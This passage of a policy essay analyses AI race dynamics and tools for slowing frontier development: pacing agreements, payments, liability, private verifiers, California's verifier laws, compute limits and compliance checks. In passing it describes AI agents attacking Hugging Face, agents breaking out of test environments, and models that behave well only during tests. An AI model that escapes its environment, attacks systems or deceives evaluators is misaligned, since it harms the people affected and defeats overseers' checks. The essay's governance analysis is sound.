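Even above the thresholds, companies whose AI is already far ahead of safety may keep racing. With the numbers used here and a constant hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched companies would stop for up to about 2.6 years to let safety catch up. A longer wait would not be worthwhile, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger from their existing models. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before the gap gets large.

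Faster safety research also helps. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the first threshold from 2 percent to 1 percent, because keeping pace with safety then means giving up less growth.

The model includes only the companies' own losses. They would race if the risk of disaster were 1 percent a year, which amounts to an 18 percent chance over 20 years. If society lost 1,000 units in a disaster, its expected loss would be about 10 units a year. Developers' willingness to race is therefore not evidence that the danger is acceptable to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find restraint easier to sustain if they took some of society's losses into account.

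### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

A company may develop a model long before releasing it. If its rival sees only the released version, the company can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that lead as the length of the delay multiplied by (1 − g). With g = 0.5, a year of secret racing gives a company a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too.

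An agreement can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers, pacing breaks down at a constant hazard of 2.1 percent if capabilities stay hidden for more than about five months. At 3 percent, it holds even if they stay hidden for almost five years, because the race that follows would be much worse for the cheat. Pacing fails below 2 percent however short the delay, and can hold above 5 percent with any delay.

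Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by working inside the companies and reporting on unreleased models. Openness therefore looks more useful for developers trying to keep an agreement than it did in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Four cases

The tests give different answers for different activities, even when the same developers are involved.

| | Chatbot prices | Reliability of coding agents | Release of a model with dangerous biological knowledge | Large-scale automated AI research |
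|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Rival developers | Mostly buyers | Everyone | Everyone |
| Can buyers see the risk? | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Advantage of coming first | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Possibly very large |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Yes | Usually | No | Perhaps not |
| Could a rule work? | No special rule needed | Yes, for products sold at home | Yes at home, but not for foreign releases | Not yet |
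| Likely response | Leave alone | Guide | Manage | Manage, once someone can check compliance |

#### Chatbot prices

In June 2026 Google cut its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). OpenAI announced its small GPT-5.6 Luna model that month at $1 per million input tokens, then cut the price to $0.20 five weeks later, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). OpenAI's own chart showed that Luna at the old price would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. This is good evidence that OpenAI cut the price in response to a rival, and not just because computing had become cheaper.

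A price war hurts the companies in it but is mostly good for everyone else. If a developer sells below cost to drive out its rivals, existing antitrust law may apply.

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. If this competition leaves thin profits, safety budgets could shrink, as they may have at small airlines. That risk would be a reason to require a minimum amount of testing, not a minimum price.

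#### Reliability of coding agents

Companies can try a coding agent on unimportant work first, keep backups and switch to another if it proves unreliable, so leaving competition alone would be fine if only buyers were harmed. But faulty code also affects people who never chose the agent, so there is a case for guiding developers by making them pay for some of the damage to them.

Mondaq reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products, so she would probably see less need for new measures. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Anyone who wants AI to meet the airlines' standard will probably want common rules as well as liability.

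The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI wasn't selling that model, so customers couldn't have avoided it by choosing a competitor. People who see the attack as an extreme reliability problem will want OpenAI to pay for the damage, while those who see it as an early loss of control will want common limits on how developers test such agents. The second view seems more convincing for agents that can break out of their test environment, but it doesn't justify the same limits on every coding assistant.

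#### Dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose a model could substantially help a malicious user make a virus that causes a pandemic. Most of the victims would never have used the model, and honest customers would have no reason to notice the danger. A malicious customer might prefer the model because it offers this help.

Liability would be too weak. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage and the developer were worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value when it listed, its shareholders couldn't lose more than 15 percent of that. The victims might also be unable to prove that the model had contributed. Requiring all developers to test models and add safeguards before release is therefore a better response. If a developer can't make a model safe enough, it should avoid releasing it, especially in a form that anyone can download, because it can't take back downloaded copies.

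People can agree with all of this and still disagree about a particular model. Suppose its release would bring 10 units of benefit and a pandemic would do 100,000 units of harm. The release breaks even if it raises the chance of a pandemic by 0.01 percentage points. A biologist who thinks the hard part of causing one is laboratory skill might put the increase at 0.001 points, while one who thinks the model can teach that skill might put it at 0.1. Only the first would release the model, and no test so far can measure such small probabilities directly.

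They may also disagree about foreign rivals. If a Chinese developer released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, an American rule might delay the danger by only about seven months, the average time by which Chinese models trail American ones. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Otherwise the rule would achieve little without an international agreement.

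#### Automated AI research

The hardest case is a developer that uses AI on a large scale to build better AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers, warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Buyers can't judge this risk because the work happens before there is a product. Recursive self-improvement could also make the reward for coming first very large.

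These answers favour managing the activity, but a limit would have to cover the main rivals in both the United States and China, and somebody would have to check work that developers do in private. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a limit possible, though they don't yet ask for the limit itself. In the meantime, requiring developers to show outside evaluators their unreleased models would make it easier to discover a secret race.

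Much of the disagreement is about the size of the danger. Someone who thinks that automated research will improve AI gradually would leave competition alone or require only disclosure. Someone who expects a sudden leap and doubts that inspectors could keep up would rather avoid it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, two people can agree on the hazard and still disagree about whether China's developers would slow down if American ones did.

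People also disagree about who gets hurt by a slowdown. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that claims the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. To a subscriber waiting for a better model, a joint slowdown looks much like a joint price rise, but someone who thinks the next model might be uncontrollable would value the slowdown because it delays that model.

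The signatories disagree with one another. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. That position is sensible even for someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary. If there is a 5 percent chance of needing one, and having the tools ready would then save 40 units, the expected saving is 2 units, so the tools are worth building for anything less than that.

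## Changing what developers are rewarded for

A government can guide competition by paying for safety results, buying only from careful developers, or making careless ones pay for the damage they cause. Anyone can publish ratings of how careful developers are. All of these measures fail if a developer still makes more money by hurrying.

### How large the payment has to be

In the earlier example from Gan's model, three developers each expect to be worth $200 billion at the end of the race. A month's delay costs one of them $5.5 billion, so releasing a month early earns it about as much. The table shows how large each payment must be to cancel that gain.

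| Payment | Size needed |
|---|---|
| A certain fee for releasing early | $5.5 billion |
| A certain reward for waiting | $5.5 billion for each developer |
| A safety prize that waiting makes 50 percentage points likelier | $11 billion |
| Damages, if early release adds 5 points to the risk of an accident | $110 billion |
| Damages, if early release adds 1 point | $550 billion |

A developer pays damages only if an accident happens, so the damages must be larger than the $5.5 billion gain to cancel it. The table divides the gain by the amount that early release adds to the probability of an accident. A developer can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so damages alone can cancel the gain only if early release adds at least 2.75 percentage points to that probability and courts always make the developer pay.

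A fee for releasing early and a reward of the same size for delaying give a developer the same incentive, but they cost taxpayers different amounts. Rewarding all three developers costs $16.5 billion for each month of delay. A month's delay by all three costs them only $1.5 billion in total, so the other $15 billion is a windfall. A fee that worked would cost taxpayers almost nothing, and developers would not pay it either, because none would release early.

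Gan's model leaves out sales to customers, which would increase the payment needed to make a developer wait. Anthropic's revenue is about $6.75 billion a month, so a new AI model that raised sales by a tenth would add roughly $0.7 billion to the gain from releasing a month early. But waiting also makes the developer itself safer, which would reduce the payment. If a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the cumulative hazard by 3 percent, one developer's delay would save that developer a third of 3 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, and the payment could be smaller by that amount.

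### Prizes and purchase commitments

A government or foundation could offer a prize for a method of detecting models that behave well only during tests. The organizer could plant hidden faults in some models and count how many each entrant finds. Entrants would work towards that test, so the prize's usefulness would depend on how well the organizer chose the faults.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if somebody makes it. Several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers were paid only for doses that countries ordered, so a vaccine that met the specification but that no country ordered would have earned nothing. A government could make a similar commitment to buy software that monitors AI agents. That would also give companies without a frontier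 model a reason to work on safety.

The buyer has to describe the product years in advance, and a specification written for today's models may be useless for the next ones. The commitment also has to be legally binding, or companies will expect a later government to drop it.

Neither tool gives developers a reason to slow down. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed. But they speed up because the danger is lower, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Better safety research is still worth funding, but it isn't a substitute for making haste less profitable.

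### Government purchasing

A purchasing agency can refuse to buy from developers that skip certain tests, often without a new law. Its influence depends on how much it buys. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract is worth less than 4 percent of the $5.5 billion in the example. Purchasing conditions would matter more if banks, hospitals and other governments copied them.

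Agencies also want the best model, and may waive the conditions if its developer doesn't meet them. A buyer may even want fewer precautions. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whoever sets the conditions decides which behaviour they reward, so a legislature that wants them to reward safety should require it by law.

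### Liability and insurance

A developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so a legislature may want to require it to carry insurance. The insurer can then pay victims more than the developer could. If the insurer charges careless developers higher premiums, they also pay for part of their carelessness before any accident happens.

In the earlier example of two developers in a race, each gained $1.4 billion by skipping a test, and skipping it added a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. An insurer covering the first $140 billion of damage to others would have to raise a developer's premium by $1.4 billion for skipping the test, which would cancel the gain. That is far more cover than American nuclear plants have. They must buy insurance and contribute to each other's losses after an accident, which together provide about $16 billion.

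Insurers would also need to know which developers are careless. They have no record of AI catastrophes to judge by, and if they charge everyone the same premium, a developer gains nothing by being careful. Some insurers may refuse to offer cover. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by limiting the industry's liability, which made plants insurable but left the public to bear any damage above the limit.

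### Published safety ratings

Ratings require no legislation. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe or loss of control.

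A rating can help customers and recruits who care about safety but can't judge it themselves. To match the $5.5 billion in the example, a bad grade would have to cost a developer of Anthropic's size about 7 percent of a year's sales, even if the lost sales were all profit. Few customers seem likely to leave over a C. Recruits may care more, if Amodei is right about why people join Anthropic.

The panel relies heavily on what companies publish or choose to disclose, so a developer can raise its grade by writing better documents. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, which lets a developer dismiss a low grade as an opponent's opinion. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep its promises, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause two months after it ranked first.

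### Competing private regulators

Every tool described so far depends on someone who can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose creating a market for that skill. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry-written standards let companies make choices that belong to the public, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress.

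In their proposal, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve it. AI developers must hire a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor the developer and penalize violations. The government audits the regulators and can change the required outcome. These independent companies would take over some of the testing that developers now do themselves, such as trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

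China already has numerical targets of this kind. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The standard also sets the size of the question banks. In a regulatory market, the government would set only the percentages, and private regulators would find the best way of testing.

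Private regulators could work in several countries at once, with a licence in each, and governments could agree to recognize each other's tests. This would help with developers that operate across borders. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that the system would suit every problem. (Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.)

#### Choosing the most lenient verifier

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose a strict verifier takes three months to approve a model, a lenient one takes one month, and each month of delay costs the developer $5.5 billion. The lenient verifier saves the developer $11 billion, so the developer would choose it even if it charged a billion dollars more. Strict verifiers would lose clients or become lenient too, shifting the race to the bottom from developers to verifiers.

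The original version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), tries to prevent this by requiring all private regulators to meet the government's target for public goals and letting them compete only on such things as price and convenience. This works as long as the government can tell when a regulator has missed the target. If the target is to prevent a rare catastrophe, the government may not find out until it is too late.

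Changing who chooses and pays the verifier can also help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. A government could do the same with AI verifiers, though safety assessments are much harder to recheck than pollution readings.

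#### Paying verifiers to stay alert

The government could also pay verifiers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, find that this fails. In their model, each verifier decides whether to be thorough, which costs 1 unit more than being cursory. A thorough verifier has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe developer, and a cursory one has none. Developers see how thorough their verifier is before they decide whether to be safe.

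Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what a verifier earns when either payment is 1.2 units.

| How developers behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
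| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. With a bounty, a thorough verifier deters developers from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. It does better by becoming cursory, and the developers then go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a verifier that deters everyone never collects it.

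With the vigilant incentive, the thorough verifier keeps its 1.2 units and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while the cursory one has to pay the money back. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. If cursory verifiers sometimes caught unsafe developers, the payment would have to be slightly larger, because they would sometimes keep the money by luck.

The other two rows show why this doesn't always work. When developers are always safe, a cursory verifier keeps the payment without doing the work, so verifiers become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. When developers are always unsafe, even a thorough verifier misses too many of them to break even. In simulations where verifiers and developers copy whoever is doing best, many but not all verifiers become thorough. A much larger payment would make more of them thorough, but they would also slow developers down when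 the risk is too small to justify it.

A vigilant incentive works only if the government finds out what verifiers miss, so the government needs skilled inspectors of its own. The model assigns developers to verifiers, so it can't show whether the payment would stop developers from seeking out a lenient verifier. A government that adopted vigilant incentives should therefore probably assign the verifiers too.

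#### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws on private AI verifiers. Under the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, poor security or conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

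A developer may pay a designated verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops developers from paying for approval outright, but they can still choose their verifier and hire a different one next time, so verifiers still have reason to please them. The threat of losing designation works a little like a vigilant incentive, since a verifier that misses something serious could lose future business.

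SB 813 is voluntary, which is its most important difference from Hadfield and Clark's proposal. No developer has to hire a verifier, and the law sets no safety outcome for verifiers to achieve. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill offered developers more. In 2025 the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. Dropping the presumption weakened both incentives. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes another version with two sets of standards, one for meeting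 the law and one for developers that substantially exceeded it. The higher standard would have given developers something to compete for, but the enacted law omits it.

The second law has more force but covers less. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. Auditors may not audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They also may not assign staff who, within the previous year, had a significant role at the company in the work under audit. The state can remove violators from the register, and employees can report misconduct.

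An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted law only bars the individuals doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must give its report to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so customers may never learn which developers did badly.

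Both laws set rules for verifiers before there is much demand for their services. Another legislature could create that demand by requiring audits, or a purchasing agency could create it by buying only from developers that pass an audit.

### Publishing capability research

Gan describes a very different approach, which is to make it impossible for any developer to get ahead. If every developer had to publish its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge and reach each new level of capability together. Research would then no longer improve a developer's odds of winning the prize.

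Publication would also remove the hazard externality. A developer would still count only a third of the danger it adds, but publication would split the progress from its research equally among all three developers, so it would also get only a third of the benefit. It would therefore weigh benefit and danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

In the money example, research that would bring a developer's own arrival forward by a month is worth $5.5 billion to it if the findings are secret. If they are public, the same research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third of a month. The developer then gains only from the shorter wait, which is worth a third of $0.5 billion, or about $0.17 billion. The hurdle for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.25 to 0.25 percent, the same fall as under a common rule.

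Gan gives three reasons why real publication would achieve less:

- Developers may publish late. In the baseline, a developer that kept a finding to itself for four months would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.35, so part of the contest would return.
- Developers may keep some research private, and would again have a reason to hurry that research. An inspector would have to establish that a company had published everything, which is harder than checking what it did publish.
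- Foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model leaves them out, but an American law that helped Chinese developers catch up without binding them could make the race between the two countries closer.

Smaller companies and malicious users could also read the findings. If publication allowed 20 more companies to build dangerous models, the added danger could outweigh the benefit of slowing down the original three. Publication would slow the race by taking away much of the reward for inventing anything, which would be a loss where the inventions are safe. Publishing only safety findings carries much less risk of spreading dangerous capabilities, but it leaves developers free to race on capability.

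## Setting common rules on safety and speed

Payments and fines change what a developer earns by hurrying, but each developer still decides how fast to go. A common rule settles part of that decision for all of them. It can set a safety floor, which is a minimum amount of testing, auditing or security, and developers that meet it can still go as fast as they like. Or it can set a speed limit, such as a cap on the computing power used for capability research, or a pause that lasts until a model passes certain tests.

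### Comparing floors and limits

Gan's model gives a rough comparison of the two. The figures in the table are illustrative, not forecasts, and assume that three racing developers have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's paper doesn't include the combined case or most of the lengths, but they follow from its equations.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|
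| None (50% of computing power goes to capability, 5% to safety) | 75% | 18 months |
| One developer cuts capability research to 10% | 68% | About 18 months for its rivals |
| All three raise safety research to 25% | 54% | 16 months |
| All three cut capability research to 10% | 52% | 28 months |
| All three do both | 20% | 28 months |
| All three cut capability research to 0.06% | 6% | 69 months |

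Raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, partly because developers respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, the most they can. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The rest of the shortfall comes from Gan's assumption that safety research has diminishing returns, with five times the computing power producing only 1.6 times as much safety knowledge.

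Cutting capability research to 10 percent achieves about as much as the safety floor, but makes the race ten months longer than it would be without restrictions. The two rules work much better together, because a slower race gives the larger safety effort more time to produce results.

The 6 percent figure is a poor guide to what a realistic speed limit could do. To reach it, developers would have to give up almost all capability research for nearly six years. If the delay can't exceed a year, the best common limit in Gan's model leaves a 47 percent risk.

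Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common limit. If one developer alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction when the same limit applies to all three. Most of that fall comes from removing the developer's own share of the hazard. Its rivals also cut their capability research, from 50 to 35 percent, but the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if they didn't. Gan also finds that rivals can respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each developer is worth without it.

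Gan treats the danger as losing control of AI, so the results exclude any benefit from a safety floor that keeps thieves from stealing an AI model or terrorists from misusing one. A legislature worried about theft or misuse has a stronger case for floors than the table shows.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asks for tools that would make it possible to slow down later, but sets neither a floor nor a limit itself. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that asking only for the tools let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it is time to slow down. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

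They disagree about what should come next. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants developers to start designing the tools before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive, according to The Decoder. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

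Amodei's September essay is more specific. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on existing models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan therefore depends on the same assumption as Gan's model, that time produces useful safety knowledge. It has three steps:

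1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
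3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

A developer can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the main danger in the employees' letter, automated AI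 research, because that research happens before release.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. He had been more explicit in January, when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." However, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

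### From principles to a law

In his second essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Three set minimum safety requirements: risk assessments, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to assess a new model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Regulators could block both training and release, so a failed test could also slow a developer down.

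The other two principles would limit the speed of development. According to Diario TI, one would stop a developer from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The other would block models that exceed certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't propose any.

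The old model can keep working during the waiting period, so the amount of progress lost depends on how much faster the new model would make research. If the new model would make research 25 percent faster, a 90-day wait sets research back by only 18 days. If research would be ten times faster, the wait sets it back by 81 days. The rule therefore has a large effect only when AI contributes a lot to its own improvement. But a developer could try to avoid the wait by training many slightly better models, none of which counts as much more capable than the last.

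Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A cap on the share of computing power used for research, as in Gan's model, would loosen over time. Gan assumes that a developer's total computing power doubles every six months, so a 10 percent share would provide as much research computing after 14 months as a 50 percent share provides at the start. A cap on the total amount wouldn't loosen this way, though researchers would still learn to do more with each chip. Capability thresholds avoid both problems but need reliable tests. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

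### What developers have done since

Evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, but thezvi reports that developers aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

Anthropic's voluntary speed limits are weaker than the law Amodei wants. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. The company has put off training its next model from November to January and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

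The six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a race this close, since Anthropic has matched some of OpenAI's best models in twelve weeks or less. But for now, each company chooses its own speed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they meant to moderate the pace of this work, not stop it.

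### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* asks whether somebody would have to tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment had broken the speed limit. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes this cost seriously.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a speed limit would delay it by a year. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today would cause 800 times as many deaths as the delay, so the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. Somebody who thinks the total risk is only 1 percent should still accept the delay if it would remove more than an eighth of that risk. But somebody who doubts that researchers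 would learn anything useful in the extra year should reject it, even if they think AI is very dangerous.

Common rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that if only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, the leading developers would write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this objection, but a company would lose it just as it became a serious competitor.

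How much the leader benefits from a speed limit depends on the kind of limit. If every developer slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for longer. If the leader has to stop at a capability threshold, its rivals can catch up until they reach it too. A competition authority should therefore worry more about a uniform slowdown than about a threshold that later developers can also meet.

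Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's proposal does require regulators to follow a defined administrative process before they block a model. That offers some protection, but a legislature would still have to decide who could appeal and how quickly.

Other critics don't trust the people making the proposals. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic wants regulation that would rely on evaluators with financial and personal ties to the company. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. O'Callahan (2026) defends the letter as sincere and suspects that some people look for hidden motives because they find it more disturbing to think that AI researchers really are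 this worried.

The argument for slowing down can be right even if the people making it have a selfish motive. But that motive is a good reason for a government to assign the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment with factories' auditors.

### Checking compliance

A safety floor is easier to check than a speed limit. An inside evaluator can see whether the company ran a test and what the result was, but it is harder to judge whether the test was good enough. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't game. A law that names particular tests would be harder to game but would go out of date sooner.

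To check a limit on research computing, an inspector would need to know how the developer used all its chips. The developer would have to report how much computing went to capability research, safety research and serving customers, and the three figures would have to add up to the total. The inspector could compare the customer figure with the number of tokens the company had billed for. This would make it hard to hide a large training run in the customer figure, but it wouldn't settle what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, is arguably both safety and capability research.

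A capability threshold requires developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so checks that begin at release would come too late. Developers could also report how much of their AI research is automated. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has asked the government to collect this information, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Anthropic already says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, but an inspector couldn't tell from this figure alone how much people still decide.

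Someone also has to check that developers follow the rules. The speakers on *ModelTalk* say that the evaluator plan relies heavily on METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has little money. They mention $10 million, which Anthropic spends on computing power in less than five hours at its third-quarter rate.

### How slow monitoring prolongs a race

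Katja Grace, writing on the AI Impacts blog, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei couldn't simply agree to pause, since all four say AI poses a huge risk. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh show that the answer depends heavily on what rivals can see. They model two companies that each advance until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. Profits depend on both companies' progress, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but the hazard depends only on the leader's progress and disappears when both have stopped.

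A company benefits from continuing as long as its profit grows faster than the hazard reduces the expected value of that profit. In a hypothetical example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for each year of progress. If a rival has stopped at the same point as the company, continuing raises the company's profit by 5 percent a year, so the company should stop after five years. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past that point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will too.

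Even then, competing companies can develop AI further than a single company would. If a company with no serious rival would gain only 3 percent a year by continuing, it would stop after three years. Two competitors would stop after between three and five years.

The result changes if each company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens, because the first to stop would fall too far behind before the other responded. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go past the five-year point. Under certain conditions, they overshoot on average by an amount at most proportional to the delay. Monthly reports would therefore allow much less overshoot than annual ones.

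Trust matters too, since a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study a case where both companies would be better off stopping immediately. If trust is low, they always race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high enough, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

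When companies have an intermediate level of trust in each other, better monitoring can make them less likely to stop dangerous development. If it takes a year to find out whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof means another year of danger, so a company may prefer to stop without it. If it takes three months, the delay is short enough that both companies are tempted to wait, and neither stops first. If it takes a day, a company can safely stop first because its rival will respond almost at once.

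A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring every developer to slow down on the same date, so that nobody has to go first. Developers would still need monitoring afterwards, because real companies, unlike those in the model, can speed up again.

### Rivals abroad

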